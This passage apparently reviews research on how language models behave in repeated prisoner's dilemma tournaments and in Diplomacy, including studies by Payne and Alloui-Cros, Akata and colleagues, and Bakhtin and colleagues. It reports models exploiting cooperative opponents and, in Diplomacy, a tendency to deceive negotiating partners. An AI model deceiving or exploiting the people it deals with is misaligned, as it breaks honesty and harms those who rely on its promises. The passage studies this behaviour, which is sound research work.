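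Repeated games provide more evidence on how models respond to betrayal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Repeating the game lets a player punish an opponent for an earlier betrayal. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this game in which models from the same three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions.

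In Payne's summary of the earlier tournaments, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even against hostile opponents, with catastrophic results, and Anthropic's model was flexible. Payne sees a striking parallel with the nuclear crises, although the tournaments used an older generation of models. The parallel is closest for OpenAI, whose models gave too little weight to an opponent's bad record in both studies.

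That tendency may not extend to all of OpenAI's models. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, kept betraying an opponent that had betrayed it once. How strongly a model reacts to a partner that has let it down therefore seems to depend on the model and perhaps on the prompt. Neither study can show whether models keep their own promises, because players in the standard game choose their moves without announcing them first.

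The board game Diplomacy comes closer to testing that. Players represent European powers, negotiate freely, and then write secret orders that everyone reveals at once. They don't have to keep their promises. Payne cites work by Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) as evidence that language models can negotiate impressively in this game but also have a troubling tendency to deceive. Diplomacy also avoids the timing problem in Payne's simulation, because players hear each other's promises and threats before they choose their moves. Researchers can then use an opponent's next orders to check whether it believed what it had just heard, and whether it believes less after someone has broken a promise.
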